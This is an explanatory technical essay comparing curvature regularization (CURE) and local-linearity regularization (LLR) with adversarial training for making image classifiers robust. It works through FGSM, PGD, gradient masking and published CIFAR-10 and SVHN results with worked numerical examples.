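# Curvature and local-linearity regularization as alternatives to adversarial training

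## Attacks, adversarial training and the shape of the loss around an image

Curvature regularization and local-linearity regularization train image classifiers to resist deliberate tampering with their input. The standard defence is adversarial training, which attacks the training images afresh at every step and trains the network on the results. It works, but it is slow because a good attack on one image takes many passes through the network. A quick attack would be enough if the network's error changed almost linearly as the image changed, so the regularizers add a term to the training objective that penalizes departures from linearity.

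### Adversarial examples and how to count them

An image classifier takes pixel values and returns one score per class. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that for every network and image they tried, they could compute a hard-to-see change that made the network give a wrong label. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise is far less harmful. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while computed changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The definition has barely changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input, made by a small crafted change to a real one, that the network gets wrong.

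The perturbation budget, ε, is the most an attacker may change any pixel value, in units of 1/255 of the brightness range. At ε = 8, the attacker may raise or lower each value by up to 8/255, about 3% of the range, independently of the others. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens et al., 2019) defines a network as robust at an image if no change within the budget alters the network's answer.

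Nobody can check that directly for a large network, because finding the worst permitted change is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard). Researchers therefore report clean accuracy, which is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, which is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack and budget. Robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack used. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%. At ε = 8, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. Each of these robust accuracies is an upper limit on accuracy under the worst permitted changes, because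 a stronger attack may fool the network on more images.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Training works through a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on one image. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the average loss over images x with labels y. Mądry and colleagues wrote the adversarial version as a min-max problem:

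$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

Here δ is the change to the image, and the condition under "max" limits the size of each entry of δ to the budget. The inner maximization is the attack and the outer minimization is the training. If the inner maximum is small at an image, no permitted change makes the network misclassify it. Training this way is difficult in practice because a developer has to solve the inner problem again for every image at every training step.

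The cheapest way to attempt it is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It uses the input gradient, the vector saying how the loss changes as each pixel changes while the weights stay fixed. Suppose the loss is exactly linear within the budget. Then a change δ alters the loss by the sum, over all pixels, of gradient times change. Each pixel contributes separately, so the attacker does best by moving every pixel the full distance ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

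$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x,y;\theta)\big)$$

When the input gradient is constant throughout the budget, a condition stated in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), FGSM raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and no other permitted change raises it more. FGSM also finds the worst permitted change for logistic regression, because the loss always increases with a linear score. Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. With a budget of a quarter of the brightness range, the attack raised the error to 99%.

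They used the same arithmetic to explain why adversarial examples exist. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, and thousands of tiny changes that each raise the loss add up to a large increase. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, which seems to conflict with defences that make the loss even more linear. The worked example below shows how the two are compatible.

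When the gradient changes within the budget, the signs FGSM uses from the original image may be wrong a short distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) addresses this by taking many small steps from a random starting point within the budget. Each step computes the gradient at the current point, moves every pixel a little in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clips any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge. For training at ε = 8, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2. PGD is an approximation, since it can stop at a local peak. But when they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not find much higher peaks.

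Each PGD step needs another backward pass, the computation that produces a gradient, so Qin and colleagues say the time adversarial training takes is roughly proportional to the number of steps. Mądry and colleagues tried training with FGSM instead, which avoids most of those passes. When the allowed perturbation was small, the loss was often close enough to linear that FGSM found nearly the same adversarial examples as PGD. When it was large, the networks learned to classify FGSM's examples correctly but had no robustness against PGD.

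### Gradient, Hessian and a loss that bends

A Taylor expansion makes "close enough to linear" precise. For a smooth loss and a small change δ,

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

where g is the input gradient and H is the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. The first two terms are the linear prediction, and FGSM maximizes exactly those. The third term is, to this order, the error of the prediction. It grows with the square of the step, so doubling the budget quadruples it. The eigenvalues of H measure the curvature of the loss in different directions. Where they are all close to zero, the input gradient hardly changes as the image moves, and the loss is locally linear.

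A one-dimensional example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Take the straight line from an image to its FGSM point at ε = 8, and let t be the distance that every pixel has moved, so that t = 0 is the image and t = 8 the FGSM point. Suppose the loss along this line is

$$\ell(t) = 0.5 + t - \frac{t^2}{8}$$

and that there are only two classes. The model is right as long as it gives the correct class a probability of at least one half, which means a loss of at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) use the same threshold in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*.

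| t | Loss | Slope of the loss | Linear prediction from t = 0 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | right |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | wrong |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0 | 4.5 | wrong |
| 6 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 6.5 | wrong |
| 8 | 0.5 | −1 | 8.5 | right |

FGSM takes a single step to t = 8, where the linear approximation predicts a loss of 8.5. The actual loss there is 0.5, the same as at the start, so a tester who relied on FGSM would record the image as safe. But every step length between about 0.2 and 7.8 fools the model. If PGD starts at the image and stays on this line, with steps of size 2, it fools the model at its first step and reaches the peak loss at its second.

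If we straighten the curve but keep its slope, the loss becomes 0.5 + t. FGSM then finds the worst point within ε = 8, where the loss is 8.5, and the model is as vulnerable as Goodfellow and colleagues would predict. A linear loss therefore makes the one-step attack reliable without making the model safe. To be safe along this line at the same ε, the model would need a slope below about 0.024. A defence built on linearity also has to reduce the gradient, either through a separate term or as a side effect of the rest of the training.

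### Gradient masking

The curved loss in the example is a case of gradient masking, in which the shape of the loss surface makes gradient-based attacks fail although adversarial examples still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes it as a lack of useful gradients for generating adversarial examples, and identifies seven defences at the ICLR 2018 conference that relied on it. Gradient masking remains one of the most common reasons why a defence first looks effective and later breaks, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024). The loss surface of the defence examined there was so spiky and had so many local minima that plain gradient descent was unlikely to find adversarial examples. The worked example is milder because its gradient points the right way and only the step length is wrong, so any attack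 that takes shorter steps succeeds.

Masking can arise unintentionally. One-step adversarial training trains the network to lower the loss only at the FGSM point, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways this can happen. The network can become robust, so that the loss is low everywhere within the budget. Or its loss surface can curve so that FGSM lands on a harmless point while the true maximum stays high, as in the example. The training objective does not distinguish between these outcomes.

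They found the second outcome in a large network trained with one-step adversarial training on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared the directions of one-step and multi-step attacks using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average cosine was 0.13 for an ordinarily trained network of the same design and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network also had larger gradients, so a flat loss does not explain its lower cosine.

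Catastrophic overfitting occurs when this happens suddenly during one-step training and robust accuracy against multi-step attacks collapses, often within a single pass through the training data. The example loss roughly shows the result. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, found that after FGSM training collapses, small steps in the FGSM direction fool the network more effectively than full steps.

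### Why curvature needs a finite distance

A method that penalizes this kind of bending has to measure it, but the standard measure, the Hessian at the image itself, misses it in most image networks. Their internal units usually apply the ReLU function, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise linear, which means it divides the space of possible images into many regions, and within each region the class scores are a linear function of the pixels. The Hessian of the scores is therefore zero except on the borders between regions, which take up no volume.

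The loss keeps some curvature, because cross-entropy is a curved function of the scores. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derived it in closed form:

$$H = W\big(\operatorname{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}\big)W^{\top}$$

where W holds the gradients of the class scores and p the class probabilities. This matrix never has a negative eigenvalue. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) had already proved as much for ReLU networks in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*. Within any one region, then, the loss can be straight or curve upwards, but it cannot curve downwards. The bend that defeats FGSM in the example is a downward one. A ReLU network can produce it only through the kinks at the borders between regions, where the slope jumps.

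The curvature at an image can differ in both sign and size from the average curvature between the image and the FGSM point. With two classes, the formula gives a curvature along a line of p/(1 − p) times the square of the slope, where p is the probability of the correct class. At the example's starting point, p is about 0.61 and the slope is 1, so a ReLU network with those values would have a curvature of about +1.5 there. But the slope falls from 1 to −1 between the image and the FGSM point, so the average curvature over that distance is −0.25.

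Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the input gradient at two points a finite distance apart. For a direction z and a distance h,

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla \ell(x+hz) - \nabla \ell(x)}{h}$$

In theory, the step h between the two gradients should shrink towards zero, but it is deliberately kept finite so that the result reflects how the gradient varies across the neighbourhood in which an attacker can move. This estimate requires only two gradients, whereas the full Hessian for a CIFAR-10 image has more than nine million entries. The choice of h matters because the estimate can miss bends in the loss that are much shorter than h.

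### Three positions

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from this picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. and Qin et al. hold that a penalty on curvature, or on departures from linearity, can replace adversarial training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion keep a one-step attack in training and add a penalty to keep that attack accurate. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli argue that changing how the attack constructs its perturbation can stabilize one-step training without a penalty.

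Comparing these regularizers with adversarial training raises three questions. The first is whether a straighter loss makes a network robust or only tends to accompany robustness. The second is how much accuracy each kind of network keeps under attacks stronger than those it was trained against. The standard test for this is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The third is whether regularization saves computing time, since calculating a gradient penalty may take up the time saved by leaving out attack steps.

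## The case for replacing adversarial training by penalizing curvature

Adversarial training produces robust networks, but in 2018 researchers did not understand well how it changes the loss around an image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that it flattens the loss, and they argued that this flattening is what makes the networks robust. If they are right, a developer can leave out the attacks and penalize curvature directly.

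### What adversarial training does to the loss surface

They started with a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, already trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. They then trained it for another 20 epochs (passes through the training data) on adversarial images made with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the nearest class boundary by a flat surface and steps just across it. They also ran 10 such epochs on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. Because they fine-tuned an existing network instead of training a new one on adversarial images, they could compare the same network before and after, with fewer other differences.

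Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a "curvature profile" for 100 random test images. The profile consists of all 3,072 eigenvalues of the input Hessian, sorted by size and estimated from gradients a finite distance apart. In the original CIFAR-10 network, almost all the eigenvalues were close to zero and a few were large. Judging by the scales of the published plots, the profile ran from roughly −2 to 4 before fine-tuning and from about −0.04 to 0.06 afterwards, so the largest eigenvalues shrank by a factor of several dozen. The negative eigenvalues must come from kinks that the finite step crossed, since a ReLU network cannot bend downwards anywhere else.

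Fine-tuning also changed how the attacks compare. These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4:

| Attack | Original network | After adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD-7 | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD-20 | 0.2% | 56.9% |

The gap between one-step and twenty-step attacks fell from about 38 points to about 4. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this somewhat paradoxical because the fine-tuned network is more robust yet "easier to fool", in the sense that a simple attack does almost as well as an elaborate one. They attribute the narrow gap to the lower curvature, which explains it directly because one step is enough where the gradient hardly changes. Lower curvature does not explain the higher accuracy in the same way, since a linear loss can also be steep.

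The more linear network was more robust here. Goodfellow and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they blamed linearity for the fragility of networks.

Newer measurements show that adversarial training also flattens the decision boundary, the surface where the scores of two classes are equal. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundary's curvature around 50 CIFAR-10 test images. The difference between adversarially and ordinarily trained networks was larger in the directions where the boundary lies closest to the image than in random directions, and the training method mattered much more than the architecture or the test accuracy. In ordinarily trained networks, the boundary near an image tended to curve away from it. The link between geometry and robustness is correlational here, because adversarial training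 changed both together.

### A bound on the smallest fooling perturbation

To connect the two, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved a theorem about a classifier with two classes. Let c be the loss margin, which is how far the loss has to rise before the network gives the wrong answer. Let g be the input gradient, ν the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian H (assumed not to be negative) and u the corresponding eigenvector, of length 1. They replace the loss by its quadratic approximation and let r* be the shortest change to the image that fools the network. "Shortest" here refers to ordinary Euclidean length, not to the largest change in any one pixel. Their Theorem 1 bounds that length from both sides. Both bounds have the same form, so let d(s) be the distance at which a loss with starting slope s and constant curvature ν has risen by c. Then

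$$d(s)=\frac{\sqrt{s^2+2\nu c}-s}{\nu},\qquad d(\|g\|)\;\le\;\|r^*\|\;\le\;d(|g^{\top}u|)$$

The lower bound takes only a few lines. Write α for the length of r*. Because r* fools the network, it must raise the loss by at least c:

$$g^{\top}r^*+\tfrac12\,r^{*\top}Hr^*\;\ge\;c$$

The first term is at most ‖g‖α, which it reaches when r* points along the gradient. The second is at most να²/2, which it reaches when r* points in the direction of greatest upward curvature. So

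$$\|g\|\,\alpha+\tfrac12\,\nu\,\alpha^2\;\ge\;c$$

The left side grows with α, so α can't be smaller than the value at which the two sides are equal. Solving that quadratic gives the lower bound. The upper bound comes from moving away from the image along u or −u, whichever raises the loss. A step of length α raises the loss by |gᵀu|α + να²/2. A step that raises it by c fools the network, so the shortest fooling change can't be longer than that step.

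More upward curvature brings the nearest adversarial example closer. For example, if the gradient has length 1 and a component of 0.5 along u, and the margin is 1, the smallest fooling perturbation has a length between 0.73 and 1.0 when the curvature ν is 1, and between 0.50 and 0.59 when ν is 4. These are round numbers for illustration; with two classes and cross-entropy, the margin is at most ln 2, about 0.69.

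The two bounds coincide when the gradient points along u. Over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the average alignment (the absolute cosine of the angle between the gradient and u) was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after. Two random directions in a space of this size would have an alignment of about 0.02. With an alignment of 0.90, the upper bounds in the example drop to 0.78 and 0.52, so the theorem bounds the distance fairly tightly if the quadratic approximation holds.

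That proviso matters for a ReLU network, whose loss bends mostly at kinks. The theorem also compares losses with the same gradient, but training doesn't hold the gradient fixed. In the example with ν = 1, removing the curvature would raise the lower bound from 0.73 to 1.0, and so would halving the gradient while leaving the curvature alone. The theorem therefore supports shrinking the gradient as much as shrinking the curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the bound depends on the gradient, but warn that a small gradient can make gradient-based attacks fail on a network that is still vulnerable. They add that earlier penalties on gradient size had not produced significant robustness on complex data. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, later came within 5 points of adversarial training on ImageNet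 with such a penalty.

The third assumption, which matters more for what follows, is that the curvature is positive, so the loss bends upwards and reaches the threshold for a mistake sooner than a straight line would. The example loss in the background section, 0.5 + t − t²/8, bends downwards, with a curvature of −0.25. This delays the first mistake slightly, from t = 0.193 on a straight line to t = 0.198. Theorem 1 therefore gives no reason to remove this curvature, which is harmful because it makes FGSM's linear approximation of the loss less accurate.

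Two of the same researchers later described the limits of the geometric argument in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020). The paper notes that curved decision boundaries are not necessarily easier to attack than flat ones, because vulnerability depends on the distance to the boundary, not its shape. It adds that in neural networks, the directions in which the loss is curved do seem to be correlated with the directions of successful attacks. I take this to mean that the case for penalizing curvature depends mostly on the experiments rather than the theorem.

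The lower bound becomes a guarantee if ν is an upper bound on the curvature everywhere, not just its value at one image, because the derivation above then holds for any smooth loss without the quadratic approximation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues named provably robust networks as their next goal. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) pursues the same idea by combining curvature bounds for the individual layers into one for the whole network, which a developer can then penalize during training.

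### From the Hessian to a penalty

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to determine whether low curvature causes the robustness or is a by-product of something else that adversarial training does. They built a penalty that reproduces only the flattening, called CURE (curvature regularization), and derived it in four steps.

The penalty starts from the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, which equals the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squares of all the entries of H. Squaring treats positive and negative eigenvalues alike, so the penalty also covers negative curvature, which the theorem leaves out.

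Computing millions of second derivatives for every image is out of the question, so the second step replaces the sum by an average. Draw a random vector z whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of ‖Hz‖² over many such vectors is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, because the products of different entries of z average to zero and the squares average to one. The third step replaces Hz by the difference between two gradients a distance h apart:

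$$\sum_i\lambda_i^2\;=\;\mathbb{E}_z\|Hz\|^2\;\approx\;\frac{1}{h^2}\,\mathbb{E}_z\big\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\big\|^2$$

This is still expensive, because every random vector needs its own backward pass, and with only a few large eigenvalues most of that effort would go into directions that are already flat. So the last step drops the average and uses a single direction, the one FGSM uses, scaled to length 1:

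$$z=\frac{\operatorname{sign}(\nabla\ell(x))}{\|\operatorname{sign}(\nabla\ell(x))\|_2},\qquad L_r=\big\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\big\|^2$$

Training then minimizes ℓ + γL_r, where γ is the weight of the penalty and has absorbed the factor 1/h².

The argument depends on whether the loss curves strongly along the gradient direction. Two earlier studies suggested that it does, although both measured decision boundaries and not the loss. *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018) examined the boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in two small networks and found it almost flat in most directions. The few curved directions were largely the same from image to image, and were the ones along which the networks were vulnerable. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018) found that moving images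 far enough along the most positively curved shared directions pushed them into one particular class, largely regardless of what they originally showed.

The direct evidence for penalizing curvature in only one direction is the alignment between the gradient and the top eigenvector. That alignment is 0.90 in a network that has already gone through adversarial fine-tuning, but 0.43 in an ordinary network, which is where CURE starts. At 0.43, only about 18% of the gradient's squared length lies along the most curved direction, though this is far more than chance. The shortcut still seems to have worked in practice. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 100 random vectors per image to estimate the Frobenius norm of the full Hessian, and found that it also fell during CURE training. Using the gradient itself instead of its sign gave almost identical results.

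CURE still uses a one-step attack, since x + hz is an FGSM image. But one-step adversarial training lowers the loss at that image, whereas CURE only requires the gradient there to resemble the gradient at the original. The difference matters because Mądry and colleagues had found that training on FGSM images with large perturbation budgets gave no robustness against PGD.

### The penalty on the example loss

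Take the example loss again and treat t as the only coordinate, so that z is a step to the right. The slope is 1 − t/4. With h = 1.5, the value used for CIFAR-10, the slope falls from 1 at the image to 0.625 at t = 1.5. The difference is −0.375, and its square is a penalty of 0.14. At a weight of γ = 4 this adds 0.56 to the loss of 0.5, so the training objective more than doubles. Here are the same numbers for three other losses, with the smallest t at which each one fools a two-class model:

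| Loss | Curvature | First mistake at t | Penalty at h = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + t − t²/8 | −0.25 | 0.198 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 + t + t²/8 | +0.25 | 0.189 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 + t | 0 | 0.193 | 0 |
| 0.5 + 0.02t | 0 | 9.7 | 0 |

The penalty is zero for both straight lines, yet a very small perturbation fools the model along the steep one, while no perturbation within ε = 8 does along the shallow one. CURE has no term for the size of the gradient, so the penalty alone doesn't explain why CURE would produce robust networks.

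Part of an answer is that cross-entropy is never negative. (This argument is not in the paper, which relies on experiments instead.) Suppose the loss were exactly linear throughout the budget. If a change to the image raised the loss, moving every pixel the opposite way would lower it by the same amount. The loss starts at ℓ(x) and can't fall below zero, so no change could lower it, or raise it, by more than ℓ(x). The worst loss within the budget would therefore be at most 2ℓ(x). With two classes, every image with a loss below half of ln 2, about 0.35, would be safe, which corresponds to a probability above 71% for the correct class.

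The steep line in the table is an exception only because it covers just one side of the image. Continued to the left, it would reach zero at t = −0.5, so a real loss would have to bend before that point. If the loss is straight on both sides, ordinary training, which pushes ℓ(x) down, also forces the gradient down. This mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't prove that CURE works, because CURE compares gradients only on the uphill side and real losses are only roughly straight.

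### Settings

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used CURE to fine-tune ordinarily trained networks for 20 epochs. They raised h linearly from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs, then held it there. The weight γ was 4 for ResNet-18 and 8 for WideResNet-28×10, a network with 28 layers and ten times the usual width. Because γ absorbs the factor 1/h², the effective weight on ‖Hz‖² is about γh², which at h = 1.5 is 9 for ResNet-18 and 18 for WideResNet-28×10. Raising h therefore both widens the neighbourhood and strengthens the penalty.

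A step of h = 1.5, spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values, changes each by about 0.027. The paper gives pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255, where that change would be a small fraction of one brightness level and far inside the budget of ε = 8. I doubt that h was set on this scale, because with a top eigenvalue near 4, the quadratic term of the loss at ε = 8 could reach several hundred thousand, which is far too large for cross-entropy. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 instead, the same term is at most about 6, and the step changes each pixel value by about 7/255, against a budget of 8/255. CURE would then compare the gradient at the image with the gradient close to the edge of the budget, which fits the stated aim of measuring variation on a larger scale.

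### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

These are the original results on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under PGD-20 at ε = 8:

| Network | Accuracy | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18 | robust | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet | clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet | robust | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

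Robustness rose from 0% to 36% or 41% without any training on the loss of an attacked image, which strongly supports the idea that curvature matters. It was still 7.4 points below adversarial training on the smaller network and 4.4 points below on the larger. The abstract describes this as "on par" with adversarial training, while the body of the paper more carefully describes the results as slightly worse.

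The comparison is also inexact because the figures for adversarial training come from Mądry and colleagues, who used different networks, a narrow ResNet and a version with layers ten times as wide. Their narrow network has 16 to 64 filters per layer, while a standard ResNet-18 has 64 to 512. They also found that larger networks withstand attacks better, so CURE probably had the advantage in the ResNet-18 comparison, yet it still scored 7 points lower. The adversarially fine-tuned ResNet-18 from the start of the paper would have been a better match, but the paper reports its robust accuracy only at ε = 4.

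Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the gap but test neither. Adversarial training may have higher-order effects that an analysis based on second derivatives misses, or their choice of γ and h may not have been the best. The first explanation has some support, because the CURE network and the adversarially fine-tuned network had very similar curvature profiles. If the gap persisted between two networks with matching profiles, something other than the eigenvalues in those profiles would have to explain it.

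The pattern was the same on SVHN. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 for 20 epochs with h = 1.25, raising γ from 4 to 8 and then to 12. The fine-tuned network had 28.4% robust accuracy under PGD-10 at ε = 12, compared with 0.9% for the ordinary network and 33% for an adversarially trained one. The 33% figure again comes from another group's paper. Clean accuracy was 91.1% for the fine-tuned network, 96.3% for the ordinary one and 93% for the adversarially trained one.

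CURE reduced clean accuracy in every experiment, by nearly 14 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Jetley and colleagues had predicted something like this. They argued that networks are most vulnerable along the directions they use to tell classes apart, so suppressing a network's response to those directions must reduce accuracy. Adversarial training caused a similar drop on the smaller network and a smaller drop on the larger one. CURE's practical appeal was therefore mainly speed. The paper reports two backward passes for the penalty, compared with around ten for a strong attack.

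A penalty on gradients could cause gradient masking, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked for it in two ways on the WideResNet. First they gave PGD more steps. Robust accuracy was 41.4% with 20 steps and 41.1% with both 40 and 100. If the loss had been full of small bumps, the extra steps would probably have lowered accuracy further. Then they used SPSA, an attack that computes no gradients and estimates a good direction from the loss at randomly shifted points. If the gradients had been misleading, SPSA should have fooled the network more often than PGD, but it did so less often, leaving 44.5% robust accuracy. On a batch of 1,000 images, the two attacks reached similar results on all but a few.

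These checks make severe masking unlikely, but they are weaker evidence that 41% is close to the true figure. SPSA was the weaker attack here, and extra PGD steps optimize the same objective from the same kind of starting point. AutoAttack, which combines attacks with different objectives, did not yet exist.

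## The case for replacing adversarial training by penalizing departures from linearity

CURE checks the loss around each image at only one fixed point. In 2019, Qin and colleagues proposed a more direct method, local linearity regularization (LLR), which searches within the perturbation budget for the point where the linear prediction of the loss is most wrong and penalizes the error there.

They wanted to shorten the attack used in training without causing gradient masking. They expected that a network trained for linearity would need only a short search during training and would do almost as well against strong attacks as against weak ones.

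### The local linearity measure

The local linearity measure is the largest error of the linear prediction, ℓ(x) + gᵀδ, within the budget:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|\,\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-g^{\top}\delta\,\big|$$

(In CURE, γ stood for the weight of the penalty. Here it is a property of the loss around one image.)

On the example loss, 0.5 + t − t²/8, the error of the linear approximation is t²/8. It is largest at the FGSM point, t = 8, so γ = 8 along this line. LLR therefore looks for t = 8, where the model's answer is right, whereas an attacker would look for the peak of the loss at t = 4.

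Qin and colleagues first measured γ in WideResNet-28-10 networks that they trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, using PGD with different numbers of steps. To estimate γ, they ran 50 PGD steps that maximized the prediction error instead of the loss. The robust accuracies below are for their strongest attack, Multi-Targeted.

| PGD steps in training | Size of γ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
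|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | about 10 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | about 0.1 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 8 | about 0.1 | 87.2% | 46.0% |
| 16 | about 0.1 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

A prediction error of 10 is very large, because a loss of 0.69 can mean a wrong answer. When the number of attack steps rose from two to four, γ fell by a factor of about a hundred and robust accuracy rose from zero to 46%. The association is strong, but the extra steps changed both quantities, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the lower γ caused the higher accuracy or was a by-product.

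The prediction error depends on whether it is measured at the worst point or a typical one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion computed it at ε = 8 for two ResNet-18s, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially. In both, the error was much larger for FGSM perturbations than for random perturbations that also moved every pixel by the full budget. The error at random points can still differ greatly between networks. *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting* (Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines an average error over such points, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues computed it on 10,000 ImageNet images. It was about two orders of magnitude lower in their robust networks than in an ordinary one, and lowest after adversarial training.

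### A bound on the change in loss

The theoretical case for LLR rests on Proposition 4.1 of the paper. If the loss has a gradient at the image, then for every δ within the budget

$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)|\;\le\;|g^{\top}\delta|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x)$$

To prove it, add and subtract the linear term:

$$\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)=g^{\top}\delta+\big[\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-g^{\top}\delta\big]$$

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and by definition the bracketed term is at most γ in absolute value.

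In the published reviews of NeurIPS (2019), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer called this result trivial. It is, but it needs much less than the theorem behind CURE, which relied on a quadratic approximation and on upward curvature. For the four example losses between t = 0 and t = 8, it gives these values:

| Loss | γ | Gradient term at t = 8 | Bound on the change | Largest actual change |
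|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + t − t²/8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| 0.5 + t + t²/8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.5 + t | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 + 0.02t | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The bound is exact for the straight lines and the upward bend, but eight times too high for the downward bend, where FGSM fails.

Another NeurIPS reviewer asked why minimizing an upper bound should work better than minimizing the worst loss itself, as adversarial training does. The likely answer is that LLR discourages gradient masking. When adversarial training uses a short search, bending the loss surface can lower the training loss, whereas under LLR the same bend increases the penalty if the search finds it. A short search also underestimates γ, so the quantity LLR minimizes in practice is no longer a guaranteed upper bound.

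### The training objective and the algorithm

LLR adds both terms of the bound to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\ell(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+\mu\,\big|g^{\top}\delta_{\text{LLR}}\big|\,\Big]$$

Here δ_LLR is the change at which the linear prediction is most wrong, and λ and μ are weights that the developer chooses. For each batch of images, training goes through these steps:

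1. Compute the ordinary loss and the input gradient g at each image.
2. Draw a random starting point δ, with every entry between −ε and ε.
3. Move δ in the direction that increases the prediction error, bring any entry that has left the budget back to its edge, and repeat for a fixed number of steps.
4. At the final δ, compute the prediction error and the gradient term |gᵀδ|.
5. Add them to the loss with their weights and update the network.

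The direction in step 3 is the gradient of the prediction error with respect to δ, which is ∇ℓ(x + δ) − ∇ℓ(x) up to sign. LLR therefore searches along the same difference between gradients that CURE penalizes. This difference is zero at δ = 0, so the search can't start at the image itself.

Qin and colleagues took the steps with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each pixel's step according to earlier gradients, and used a step size of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 lets each pixel vary within a range only about 0.06 wide. Adam's first step would then move nearly every pixel to an edge of that range, much as FGSM does, and later steps would mainly determine which edge each pixel ends on.

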